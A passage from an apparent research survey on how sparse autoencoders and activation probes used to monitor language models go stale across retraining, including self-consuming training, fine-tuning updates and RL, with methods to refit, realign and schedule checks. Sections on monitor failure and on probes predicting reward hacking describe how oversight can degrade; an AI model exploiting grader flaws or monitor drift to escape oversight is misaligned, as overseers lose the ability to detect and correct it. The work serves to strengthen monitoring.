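To separate these two possibilities, Gupte and colleagues analyse a simpler tool, the linear autoencoder. It keeps k directions at right angles to one another and discards the rest of each activation. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which contains the variance in every direction, and let P be the projection onto the directions the tool keeps. If the activations average zero, the mean squared error is the variance in the discarded directions:

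error(P) = tr[(I − P)Σ]

Here tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The error is smallest when the tool keeps the k directions with the most variance. If P₀ is the best projection for the original model, and P_t and Σ_t belong to generation t, the staleness penalty is the extra error from keeping the old projection:

S = error(P₀) − error(P_t) = tr[(P_t − P₀)Σ_t]

It can't be negative, because P_t is by definition the best projection for generation t.

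Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the tool keeps one direction. It keeps the first and has an error of 1. Further training then rotates the main direction by 30 degrees and leaves the variances as they were. The old direction now captures

4 cos²(30°) + 1 sin²(30°) = 3.00 + 0.25 = 3.25

of the total variance of 5, so the frozen tool's error is 1.75. An adapted tool follows the rotation, and its error is still 1.00. The penalty is 0.75, which equals the difference between the two variances times the squared sine of the angle, or 3 × sin²(30°). Other angles give:

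| Rotation | Frozen tool's error | Adapted tool's error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 30° | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 60° | 3.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 90° | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

With more dimensions, there is one angle for each direction the tool keeps. Gupte and colleagues prove that the penalty is at least the sum of the squared sines of these angles, multiplied by the gap between the smallest variance the best tool keeps and the largest it discards. The penalty is at most the same sum multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest variances overall. In the two-dimensional example, both gaps are 3.

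The frozen tool's error can rise even when the tool is not stale. If both variances grow by 1, to 5 and 2, and nothing rotates, its error doubles from 1 to 2. An adapted tool would have the same error, so the penalty is zero.

Conversely, when two dimensions have similar variances, a small covariance between them can turn the main direction a long way while adding little reconstruction error. Suppose the variances are 1.1 and 1.0 and further training adds a covariance of 0.1. The main direction turns by about 32 degrees, but the frozen tool's error is only 0.06 higher than the adapted tool's. When the variances are 4 and 1, the same covariance turns the main direction by only 2 degrees.

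The matched control fits into the same calculation. Subtracting the gap between the two chains with adapted tools from the gap with frozen tools leaves the difference between their penalties:

frozen gap − adapted gap = S(synthetic) − S(real)

If the synthetic chain has rotated by 30 degrees and the control by 10, the frozen gap is 1.75 − 1.09 = 0.66 and the adapted gap is zero, so the entire gap between the chains is due to staleness. The measurements on Pythia and Gemma come close to this pattern. However, a linear autoencoder has neither the threshold nor the sparsity of a real SAE, so the calculation explains how such a result can arise but doesn't predict its size. It also doesn't explain why late layers move more than early ones.

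### Restored reconstruction, scattered features

Researchers mostly use SAEs to find single latents that each track a single property, but an SAE with good reconstruction may not have such latents. Gupte and colleagues tested for them with 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. For each task, they trained one probe on all the latents and another on only the one, two or five latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

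In Pythia, probes that used only a few SAE latents got worse over the generations relative to the control. The decline was largest with a single latent, and fine-tuning the SAE did not eliminate it. Probes that used all the latents declined little or not at all. The information was still in the SAE's output but spread over more latents.

A rotation inside the space that a linear autoencoder keeps can have exactly this effect. Suppose the tool keeps two directions. Latent z₁ is 1 if a text is about law and −1 if it isn't, and latent z₂ is 1 if the text is formal and −1 if it is informal. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees gives

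z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The two pairs of directions span the same plane, so every reconstruction stays the same. But the new latents have different values:

| Text | z₁ | z₂ | z₁′ | z₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about law | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Informal, about law | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Formal, not about law | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Informal, not about law | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

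A probe on z₁ identifies legal texts every time. If the four kinds of text are equally common, a probe on z₁′ alone is right at most 75% of the time, because a value of 0 can mean either an informal legal text or a formal text on another subject. A probe on both new latents is always right, because (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2 equals z₁.

This shows only that good reconstruction and scattered features can occur together. In a real SAE, the sparsity penalty works against such a rotation when the two encoded properties seldom occur together, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. Gupte and colleagues do not claim that fine-tuning rotated Pythia's latents in this way. The scattering could have come from the model's own representation or from the SAE's adaptation, since the SAE had to change more in the synthetic chain. Training new SAEs from scratch might help to distinguish these explanations,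 although new SAEs learn partly different latents even from an unchanged model.

Gemma did not show the same lasting loss. Probes with few latents were most clearly damaged in the middle layer, and fine-tuning repaired much of that damage. The early layer stayed largely stable. In the late layer, where the frozen SAE reconstructed worst, probe results fluctuated without a consistent trend. So the clearest loss of readable features did not occur in the layer that drifted most. The scattering in Pythia also may not be a general effect of self-consuming training.

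Two tests that switch latents off gave mixed results in both models. In the first test, researchers train a probe to recognise professions from biased data, such as only male professors and female nurses, then remove the latents most closely tied to gender and check whether the probe improves. Self-consuming training made this correction less effective by generation five in Pythia and in later generations in Gemma, usually more so at deeper layers. Fine-tuning the SAE did not reliably reverse the decline. In the second test, they remove the latents tied to one class and check whether only that class's probe gets worse. The effect stayed near zero or changed sign in Pythia and had no clear pattern in Gemma.

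### One chain per model

Gupte and colleagues trained each chain with only one random seed. They repeated the SAE fine-tuning three times, so their error bars measure variation between fine-tuning runs but not between chains. The steady growth over five generations and the similar results in two model families make it unlikely that the frozen SAEs failed by chance. The evidence is weaker for the differences between Gemma's layers and for the contrast between Gemma and Pythia.

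The training text was also probably harsher than what a developer would use. In earlier experiments on model collapse, losses were much smaller when developers kept the real data. Keeping it might also reduce staleness, but nobody has measured this. Both models are small by current standards. All the training was next-token prediction on unselected text, so the results don't directly show what happens under reinforcement learning, which may push features in a consistent direction.

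Nor is it clear why these models deteriorated as much as they did. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show that training a model on exact samples from its own distribution produces no change on average at the first step. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 96% and token B 4%. Training on A raises the model's preference for A by an amount proportional to 0.04, and training on B lowers it in proportion to 0.96. Since A comes up 96% of the time, the two effects cancel:

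0.96 × 0.04 − 0.04 × 0.96 = 0

Top-p sampling, a common setting, discards the least likely tokens, here those outside the top 95% of probability. The model then always writes A, and every training example strengthens its preference for A.

In each round, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its own answers. In the standard loop, which used top-p sampling and two passes over the answers, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of answers. It stayed flat with exact samples and a single pass, though they ran that version only once. Accuracy on a separate test hardly changed in the standard loop, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident. All of these results measure the model's output rather than its internal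 representations.

Pythia and Gemma also trained once on exact samples, yet their perplexity on real text rose sharply. Random errors can build up over many steps even when the average change is zero, and nearly any random displacement makes a well-trained model worse. The researchers also joined the samples end to end before cutting them into training blocks, so the models often trained on tokens in a different context from the one they were generated in. Either problem could have contributed to the rise in perplexity, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

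### How a feature is lost

A network trained on one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of individual features, each represented by a vector φ. The vector's direction shows where the layer encodes the feature, and its length shows how strongly. Further training can rotate the vector or change its length.

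Either change can make a feature harder to read by reducing its allocated capacity, which measures how far a feature has a direction to itself:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum runs over all the features in the layer, including feature i. Two features of length 1 at right angles both have a capacity of 1. If one rotates until they are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.5, and both capacities fall to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Masip and colleagues call this effect overlap. If the first feature then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. They call this shrinking fading, and a feature that fades to length zero can no longer be read.

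Later layers can also misread a feature that has kept its full capacity. If the feature's vector rotates or changes length and the later layers do not adjust, they read the wrong direction or strength. Adjusting those layers can in principle repair this readout misalignment, just as refitting repairs an old probe, but it cannot recover capacity that a feature has lost.

To predict when each effect occurs, Masip and colleagues use a model with one set of feature vectors and a readout w, whose output is the dot product of w and the activation. When the model trains on a new task, the average change in feature i's vector at each step is

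Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j s_ij − β_i) w

Here η is the learning rate and γ_j is w · φ_j, which measures how strongly the readout picks up feature j. The number s_ij is high if features i and j are often active together on the new task, and β_i is high if feature i helps predict the right answer.

A feature that is never active on the new task has s_ij and β_i equal to zero, so training leaves it unchanged, except that weight decay can shrink unused features. A feature is at greater risk if it is active in both tasks but means something different, or nothing, in the new one. Suppose such a feature has the vector (1, 1) and carries no information about the new task, and a new readout (1, 0) reads its first component. If the readout stays fixed, training removes that component and leaves (0, 1). With a second readout, (0, 1), training would remove the rest. Features therefore become more vulnerable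 as the number of readouts grows.

Simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions mostly agreed with these predictions. When successive tasks used the same features, the model lost 36% of its old accuracy if those features were uninformative for the new task, 33% if they had the opposite meaning, and 21% if they had the same meaning. In the last case, a refitted readout lost almost no accuracy, because the features had only grown longer and the old readouts estimated their strength incorrectly. Adding layers made forgetting worse and caused even tasks with no features in common to interfere with one another.

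This suggests that self-consuming training could affect a model's internal features differently from its text. If a subject disappears from the training data, its features get no gradient and may remain even after the model stops writing about it. Common features that now occur in different contexts would be most at risk. The image generators that seldom drew glasses after several generations, but could still reconstruct them from a photograph, would fit the prediction that unused features remain. Nobody seems to have tested this in a language model.

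### Following features through five image tasks

Masip and colleagues then looked for the same effects in a real network, a small transformer that learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes one after another (for example, dogs and trucks, then cats and cars). Each pair had its own output layer. The researchers fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting versions of the network and followed the five most important latents for each task.

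Accuracy on old tasks fell as the network learned new ones. The latents' directions did not overlap much more than before, but their vectors grew shorter after the network moved on to other tasks, which suggests fading. To check whether accuracy also fell because the old output layers were misaligned with the latents' current directions, the researchers built new output layers from those directions, weighted by the latents' original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others, so misalignment probably did not cause most of the loss.

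The pattern depended on the setup and the layer. When all ten classes shared one output layer, overlap increased more and features faded less. In the version with separate outputs, features in two earlier layers gained capacity over the five tasks, whereas earlier research had found that those layers changed little.

Masip and colleagues ran the experiment with four seeds but call the results preliminary. The crosscoder had only 192 latents, and they don't know how much their conclusions depend on the way it was fitted. Its loss also included a small penalty on the length of the directions, so shrinkage may have exaggerated some of the fading. People labelled all the images, so the experiment tested training on a series of new tasks, not recursive training.

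### Losses in the readout, and attempts to hold features still

Language models may do most of their forgetting in the readout matrix rather than in the features of the middle layers. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters while training them on new text. Forgetting was concentrated in the readout matrix's rows for tokens that were rare in the new text.

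The optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam, the standard method for training language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant ε. If that size is a negligible 10⁻⁷ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the weight still moves by up to 91% of a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ reduces this to about 1%. Raising ε for the readout alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, across models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5%.

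Self-consuming training also makes rare tokens rarer, although these models did not train on their own output. An SAE at layer 8 of Pythia cannot detect a change in the readout, so some of the rise in perplexity might come from a part of the network that Gupte and colleagues did not examine.

Other researchers have used SAEs to limit change during training. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) apply a frozen SAE while Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B learn a sequence of tasks. They measure each latent's drift as the average absolute change in its strength on a set of texts. The training loss penalises drift in the features they want to preserve and too little drift in the features the new task needs. An earlier method, *SAE-FD* (2026), trains the model to reproduce stored SAE features from previous tasks. Ning and colleagues report matching its results with about a third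 of the compute per training step.

They also tested whether they could pick out the units that matter for a given task. SAE latents scored 0.87 to 0.88 and single neurons scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Protecting features could therefore interfere less with new learning than protecting weights, and it might keep an old dictionary usable for longer. But the penalty does not cover changes in directions outside the frozen SAE's dictionary.

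### Self-play over many rounds

The longest recursive runs with internal measurements come from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself. At each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the network then trains to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained a network for a million steps. Every 1,000 steps, the latest version began playing the new games, so about a thousand successive versions generated the training data.

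The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of AlphaZero, and at many checkpoints, for a wide range of human chess concepts, from whether a player has two bishops to how safe the king is. All the probes used positions from human games, so a change in a probe's accuracy could not come from a change in how AlphaZero played. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board position and on random targets.

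Many concepts became readable from AlphaZero's network at about the same point early in training, when its choice of moves was also changing fast. The network at first evaluated positions mainly by the number and value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave very similar results, so the order in which AlphaZero acquired human concepts was fairly reproducible, even though no human games were used in training.

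This is encouraging for predicting what a recursively trained model will represent, but chess has advantages that language lacks. The rules determine who won, and the search improves on the network's own choice of moves, so each round adds information the previous network lacked. In that respect, self-play is more like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than training on unselected text. McGrath and colleagues refitted their probes at every checkpoint, so their results show when information became readable, but not how long an old probe would have kept working.

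*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used both probes and behavioural tests to study AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. It reports that AlphaZero encoded many short-term concepts and, by the end of training, could use all the helpful ones to win. One was the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent cannot separate. Information related to the bridge was present earlier, but AlphaZero could use the concept only from about 60% of the way through training. AlphaZero was worse at concepts about which moves to avoid. Probes for these were less accurate, and in a quarter of the behavioural tests the fully trained program still played moves that could not affect the result.

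## Tests of whether a monitor survives a model update, and how to monitor successive rounds

A developer with a working monitor needs to know whether it will still work on the next version of the model. Several papers from 2026 tested this by fitting a probe to one version and applying it unchanged to later ones. Only one covers a form of recursive training (reinforcement learning with a coding reward). The others cover single rounds of fine-tuning or successive checkpoints from pretraining.

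Most of these papers measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when an update shifts the scores enough to stop a monitor from working. Suppose harmful prompts score 0.9, harmless ones score 0.3, and the monitor gives a warning at 0.8. If an update lowers every score by 0.2, the AUC is still 1, but the monitor no longer gives any warnings.

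### Which updates make a probe stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and a fourth distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested each frozen probe on the same held-out prompts.

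Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. The other seven fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA). Three of these each trained an adapter on general instructions, safe behaviour or the removal of personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model that was already quantized.

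Before the full experiment, Duan defined a large loss as a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 and a failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large losses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Separate and merged adapters gave almost the same results, so the losses must have come from the change in the weights, not from how the adapter was attached. The percentages come from 2,520 measurements, but these cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each measured at six layers with five probes. The evidence is therefore weaker than 2,520 independent measurements would be.

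The kind of monitor mattered almost as much as the kind of update. Probes for personal information had large losses in 57% of measurements, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests and their lookalikes. Quantization accounted for a third of these measurements but hardly any of the large losses. Counting only fine-tuning, the personal-information probes had large losses in at least 82% of measurements. Some of the adapters had been trained to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have changed the activations these probes use. But safety training did not cause similar losses in the probes for unsafe requests, so retraining a behaviour does not always make the corresponding monitor stale.

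A small drop in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. The median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because the test set has about 150 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit depends on one or two of them.

In 42 of the cases, Duan also fitted a new probe to the updated model. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if the old probe's AUC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a typical new probe would have reached about 0.898. So a linear probe could still extract most of the information even where the old probe had become less accurate.

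### The gap between frozen and refitted probes

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows a probe over a longer series of changes. It uses public checkpoints from a run that trained OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigns a task to each of several names, adds distracting text and then asks for the task assigned to one of them. The probe predicts the right task from the activation at the last token.

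A probe fitted to the base model had an accuracy of 0.864. Applied unchanged to later checkpoints, it got worse at each one and ended at 0.714. Probes refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792. The loss of the frozen probe therefore splits into two parts:

0.864 − 0.714 = 0.150

0.864 − 0.792 = 0.072

0.150 − 0.072 = 0.078

Refitting recovers 0.078, which shows that the frozen probe had become less compatible with the later checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the figures do not separate rotation from lost information, so we cannot assume that the 0.078 is rotation and the 0.072 is lost information.

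For example, suppose a model encodes a property twice, so that its activation is (1, 1) when the property is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent. A probe uses only the first number. Further training erases that copy, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). The frozen probe now gives both cases the same score, while a refitted probe uses the second number and is always right. The gap in accuracy between the two probes is as large as it can be, even though training only erased one copy and rotated nothing.

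The 0.072 that refitting doesn't recover is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have lost the information, or it may now encode it at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

The information may not have become harder to read at all. In a separate test with ten names per prompt, the performance of refitted probes showed no detectable trend over 2,400 training steps, although the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. Both findings come from a single training run, and the paper's release lacks the raw data for some of the results. Refitting recovered about half of the loss here, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's experiments. Reinforcement learning may have changed the representation more deeply than a small adapter does, but the tasks and measures differ too much to be sure.

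Training can also make information easier for a probe to read. When developers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on example answers, probe accuracy on the names-and-tasks problem rose from 0.787 to 0.953, then stayed level through two more stages of training. A probe refitted to an updated model might therefore be less accurate than it could be, even if it matches the old probe's accuracy.

### A probe that kept working through pretraining

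*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for estimating benchmark scores during pretraining without making every checkpoint write thousands of answers. The probe takes a checkpoint's activations for a question and predicts the probability that the checkpoint would answer correctly. The best design is a small transformer that receives activations from every layer. Once trained on one checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, it can assess a later one in about 3 minutes instead of 47.

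They also trained LoRA adapters inside the language model to make the prediction. The table shows how an early probe performed on the last checkpoint of the same run.

| Model and probe | Step of the probe's training checkpoint | AUC on that checkpoint | AUC on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, small transformer | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Apertus-8B, small transformer | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |

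On the last Apertus checkpoint, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.786, and the old probe's was 0.043 lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the LoRA probe's poor results to its dependence on the exact weights it was trained with. All the checkpoints in the table also inherit their weights from the one where the probe was trained, which should help keep their internal coordinates similar.

The paper's conclusion that the relation between a model's activations and its success is an invariant property of the architecture seems too strong. Some questions are hard for every checkpoint, and a probe that had learned to recognize those questions would transfer well even if it measured nothing about the particular model.

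Their robustness test points to such a problem. They damaged an OLMo checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which reduced its real average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop. Yet the probe's AUC was still 0.76, because it could tell easier questions from harder ones. A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect a change in the model.

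### Refitting, realigning and choosing what to check

Refitting the probe is the obvious fix, and how much work it takes depends on the labels. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who has kept the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe. But labels such as "this answer was a lie" describe one model's behaviour, so someone has to collect new ones for the next model.

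Duan tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same ordinary prompts through both versions of the model and finds a matrix A that turns each new activation into something close to the old one. The old probe h then scores the converted activation:

score = h(A a_new)

In the toy model with a rotated truth direction, a true statement's activation moved from (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), and a false statement's moved from (0.2, 1.0) to (−1.0, 0.2). The matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) reverses both moves, so the old probe again returns 0.88 and 0.25. Anyone can find this matrix from the two pairs of activations without knowing which statement is true.

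Duan tested this in 216 cases. In 105 the probe did not need repair, and the method repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the results were much better than it required. Probes for personal information had an average AUC of about 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. When Duan deliberately mispaired the activations, the probes got much worse, so the improvement was not an artefact of the fitting.

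Realignment makes an old probe usable again, but it cannot show what the probe now measures. If a new round of training has made the model encode what graders accept instead of what is true, a matrix fitted on ordinary prompts may map the new representation onto the old one. So far, the method has been tried only after single updates.

Duan trained a predictor that could help a developer with dozens of probes decide which to check first after an update. It estimates each probe's loss from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between its two classes. For types of update the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past cases. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them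 by predicted loss would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the alternatives.

For a language model the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.67 against 0.64, a smaller improvement than Duan had required in advance. The study included only two language models, so the predictor had just one to learn from. Duan recommends using such predictions only to decide the order of checks, never to replace them.

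### Relative representations

A different approach is to build the probe on something that should change less than the activations themselves. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used 300 or 600 anchors and measured the angle between the activation a and each anchor's activation c:

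angle = arccos(a · c / (‖a‖ ‖c‖))

The probe receives this list of angles instead of the activation. Suppose an activation in a plane points at 30 degrees and two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The list is (30, 60). If another model's representations are all rotated by 90 degrees, the activation points at 120 degrees and the anchors at 90 and 180, so the list is still (30, 60). The list also has the same length whatever the model's width. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to choose matching layers in the two models.

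With this method, the researchers could fit a probe on one model and use it on another that shared no training history with it. Measured by AUC above chance, the transferred probe achieved 99% of the performance of a probe fitted on the second model when predicting which answer to a trivia question the model would choose, 91% when predicting the correct answer, 88% when predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be right, and 85% when detecting unsafe output. For these figures, the researchers used labelled data from several other models to choose the best source probe. Ordinary probes performed at chance on the trivia questions when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models have the same width and depth.

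Transfer failures are harder to predict. Transferred probes for mathematics had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance. A probe fitted on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probes did not detect it. Every transferred probe for truthful answers also performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B. A probe transferred well from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, but not in the other direction. Transfer also reduced performance more at low false-alarm rates, where most monitors have to operate.

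Bakker and Louizos then tested the method on updates to a single model. They fitted probes to detect unsafe requests in two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the average drop in AUC, in hundredths, across LoRA and QLoRA.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Relative, several layers | Relative, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
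| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

Probes using relative representations from several layers clearly lasted longer, but those using one layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The researchers kept the anchor activations from before the update, so the quarter turn in the example would change the list from (30, 60) to (120, 30), and the argument about rotation cannot explain the result. When they recomputed the anchors with the updated model, which should cancel a rotation, the probes using several layers did about as well in some cases and worse in others. Perhaps combining several layers makes a probe less sensitive to a large change in any one of them.

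These results also conflict with Duan's on one point. Both studies took their unsafe requests and safe lookalikes from XSTest. Duan's probes for telling the two apart were the most stable of the four kinds, with a median loss of 0.005, while Bakker and Louizos saw ordinary probes lose 0.05 to 0.10. The studies used different fine-tuning data, and Duan's figure also includes quantization. A monitor that survives one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not survive another.

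### Monitors and rewards during training

Training can also change what a monitor measures when the monitor's score is part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores to make three models less harmful or less dishonest, and kept updating the probes as the models changed. New linear probes fitted from scratch afterwards still worked, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the fine-tuning, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. But the test examples were of the same kind as those used to fit the probes, and the fine-tunes used adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A cautious developer could keep at least one probe out of the objective and use it only for evaluation.

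Researchers have also used probes to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe score that predicts it during training. The researchers collected answers that the training reward accepts but a stricter standard rejects, then used a probe on this fixed set to score each checkpoint during reinforcement learning.

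The probe score provided information that current behaviour did not. Checkpoints that exploited the reward in less than 5% of attempts but had a high probe score were exploiting it in 37% of attempts twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already exploited it in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score were at 25% after the same number of steps. However, developers need a standard stricter than their reward to build the diagnostic set, and they may not have one for tasks that are hard to grade.

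*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict reward hacking before a run begins. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. The same starting model can have very different onsets under different training recipes, and a model that exploits rewards more often at the start can take longer to reach that point. To forecast the next round, developers would therefore need to consider how they plan to train the model as well as measurements of the current version.

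### A procedure for successive rounds

These experiments suggest how a developer might monitor a model through many rounds of training. The developer starts with a fixed set of labelled prompts and runs every version on them in the same way. If the monitor uses activations from the model's answers, every version should also process the same answers. Otherwise, a change in what the model writes could look like a change in how it encodes information.

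The test set needs cases in which the property of interest differs from its likely substitutes. The company's truth probe, for example, might come to measure what graders accept. If truth and acceptance differ in only 20 of 1,000 test statements, a probe that has switched completely will still classify 98% of them correctly, while getting all 20 of those wrong. A separate test of a few hundred statements on which the two differ would make the switch obvious.

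After each round, the developer applies the original probe and the previous round's probe to the new model, and also fits a new one. Checking only the previous probe can miss slow drift. If a feature's direction turns by 10 degrees in each round, the previous probe's direction still captures 98.5% of the feature's strength (the cosine of 10 degrees), so each check shows little change. If the turns accumulate in the same plane, they total 90 degrees after nine rounds, and the original probe's direction captures nothing.

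The results can guide the next step:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Keep the old probe, but check its warning threshold |
| Falls | Holds | Switch to the new probe or realign the old one |
| Falls | Falls | Test other layers and more flexible probes before relying on any monitor |

A matched control helps to find the cause. Suppose the frozen probe's score falls by 0.08 on a model trained on its own output and by 0.05 on a copy trained on the same amount of real data. Only the remaining 0.03 can be attributed to the self-generated text. The developer has to repair the monitor either way, but can use the control to judge whether changing the training data would help.

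An open-ended comparison of the two versions, for example with a crosscoder, can point to possible changes that nobody has built a probe for. The developer can then write test prompts for the changes that matter and add those prompts to the fixed set for later rounds.

The next step is to check whether the model still uses what the probe measures, by steering the new version along the refitted direction and comparing the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. The check should steer towards known right answers as well as the answers the probe predicts. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering Pythia-1.4B towards the known right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors at an intermediate checkpoint, so the model already responded strongly to steering. Steering towards the probe's predicted answer corrected only 56 of those 298 errors, but 174 of 271 at the last checkpoint. A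 developer who used only the probe's answers could therefore conclude that the model had become far more responsive between the two checkpoints.

Developers should choose their limits, and what they will do if a probe crosses one, before they see any results. Duan's limits, a loss of 0.05 or an AUC below 0.70, are a possible starting point, though a monitor for rare and serious events probably needs a stricter limit at a low false-alarm rate. More checks also produce more false alarms. Four monitors at six layers over ten rounds require 240 comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 12 will go off when nothing is wrong. Choosing one layer per monitor in advance would reduce that to about two.

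Researchers have tested most of these steps separately:

| Step | Furthest published test |
|---|---|
| Frozen and refitted probes | Successive checkpoints of one reinforcement-learning run |
| Realignment without labels | Single updates of two models |
| Matched control | Five generations of self-consuming training, with SAEs and general classification tasks |
| Open-ended comparison | Single fine-tunes, mostly with a known change to find |
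| Causal check | Checkpoints from pretraining and from one reinforcement-learning run |
| Limits chosen beforehand | Single updates of two models |

Nobody appears to have published a system that runs all of these steps together over several rounds, even on a small model. A small trial would be practical, since the five-generation experiment by Gupte and colleagues needed very little training text. Adding safety probes and steering to a similar experiment would show how soon a real monitor becomes unreliable when a model is trained on its own text, and whether realignment still works after the fifth generation.

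## Reports from developers: what has been tracked inside deployed models

Developers of the most capable models keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot train probes or SAEs on the models' activations. Most public information about these models' internals comes from system cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model. These cards mainly describe behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. Some also report measurements of activations, including a few comparisons between stages of training. This training is partly recursive because it includes reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

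### Claude Sonnet 4.5 early and late in post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The company trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, so post-training did not make the SAE outdated, unlike self-consuming training in Pythia and Gemma. But these measures are averages, and they could hide a rare new feature that the SAE lacks.

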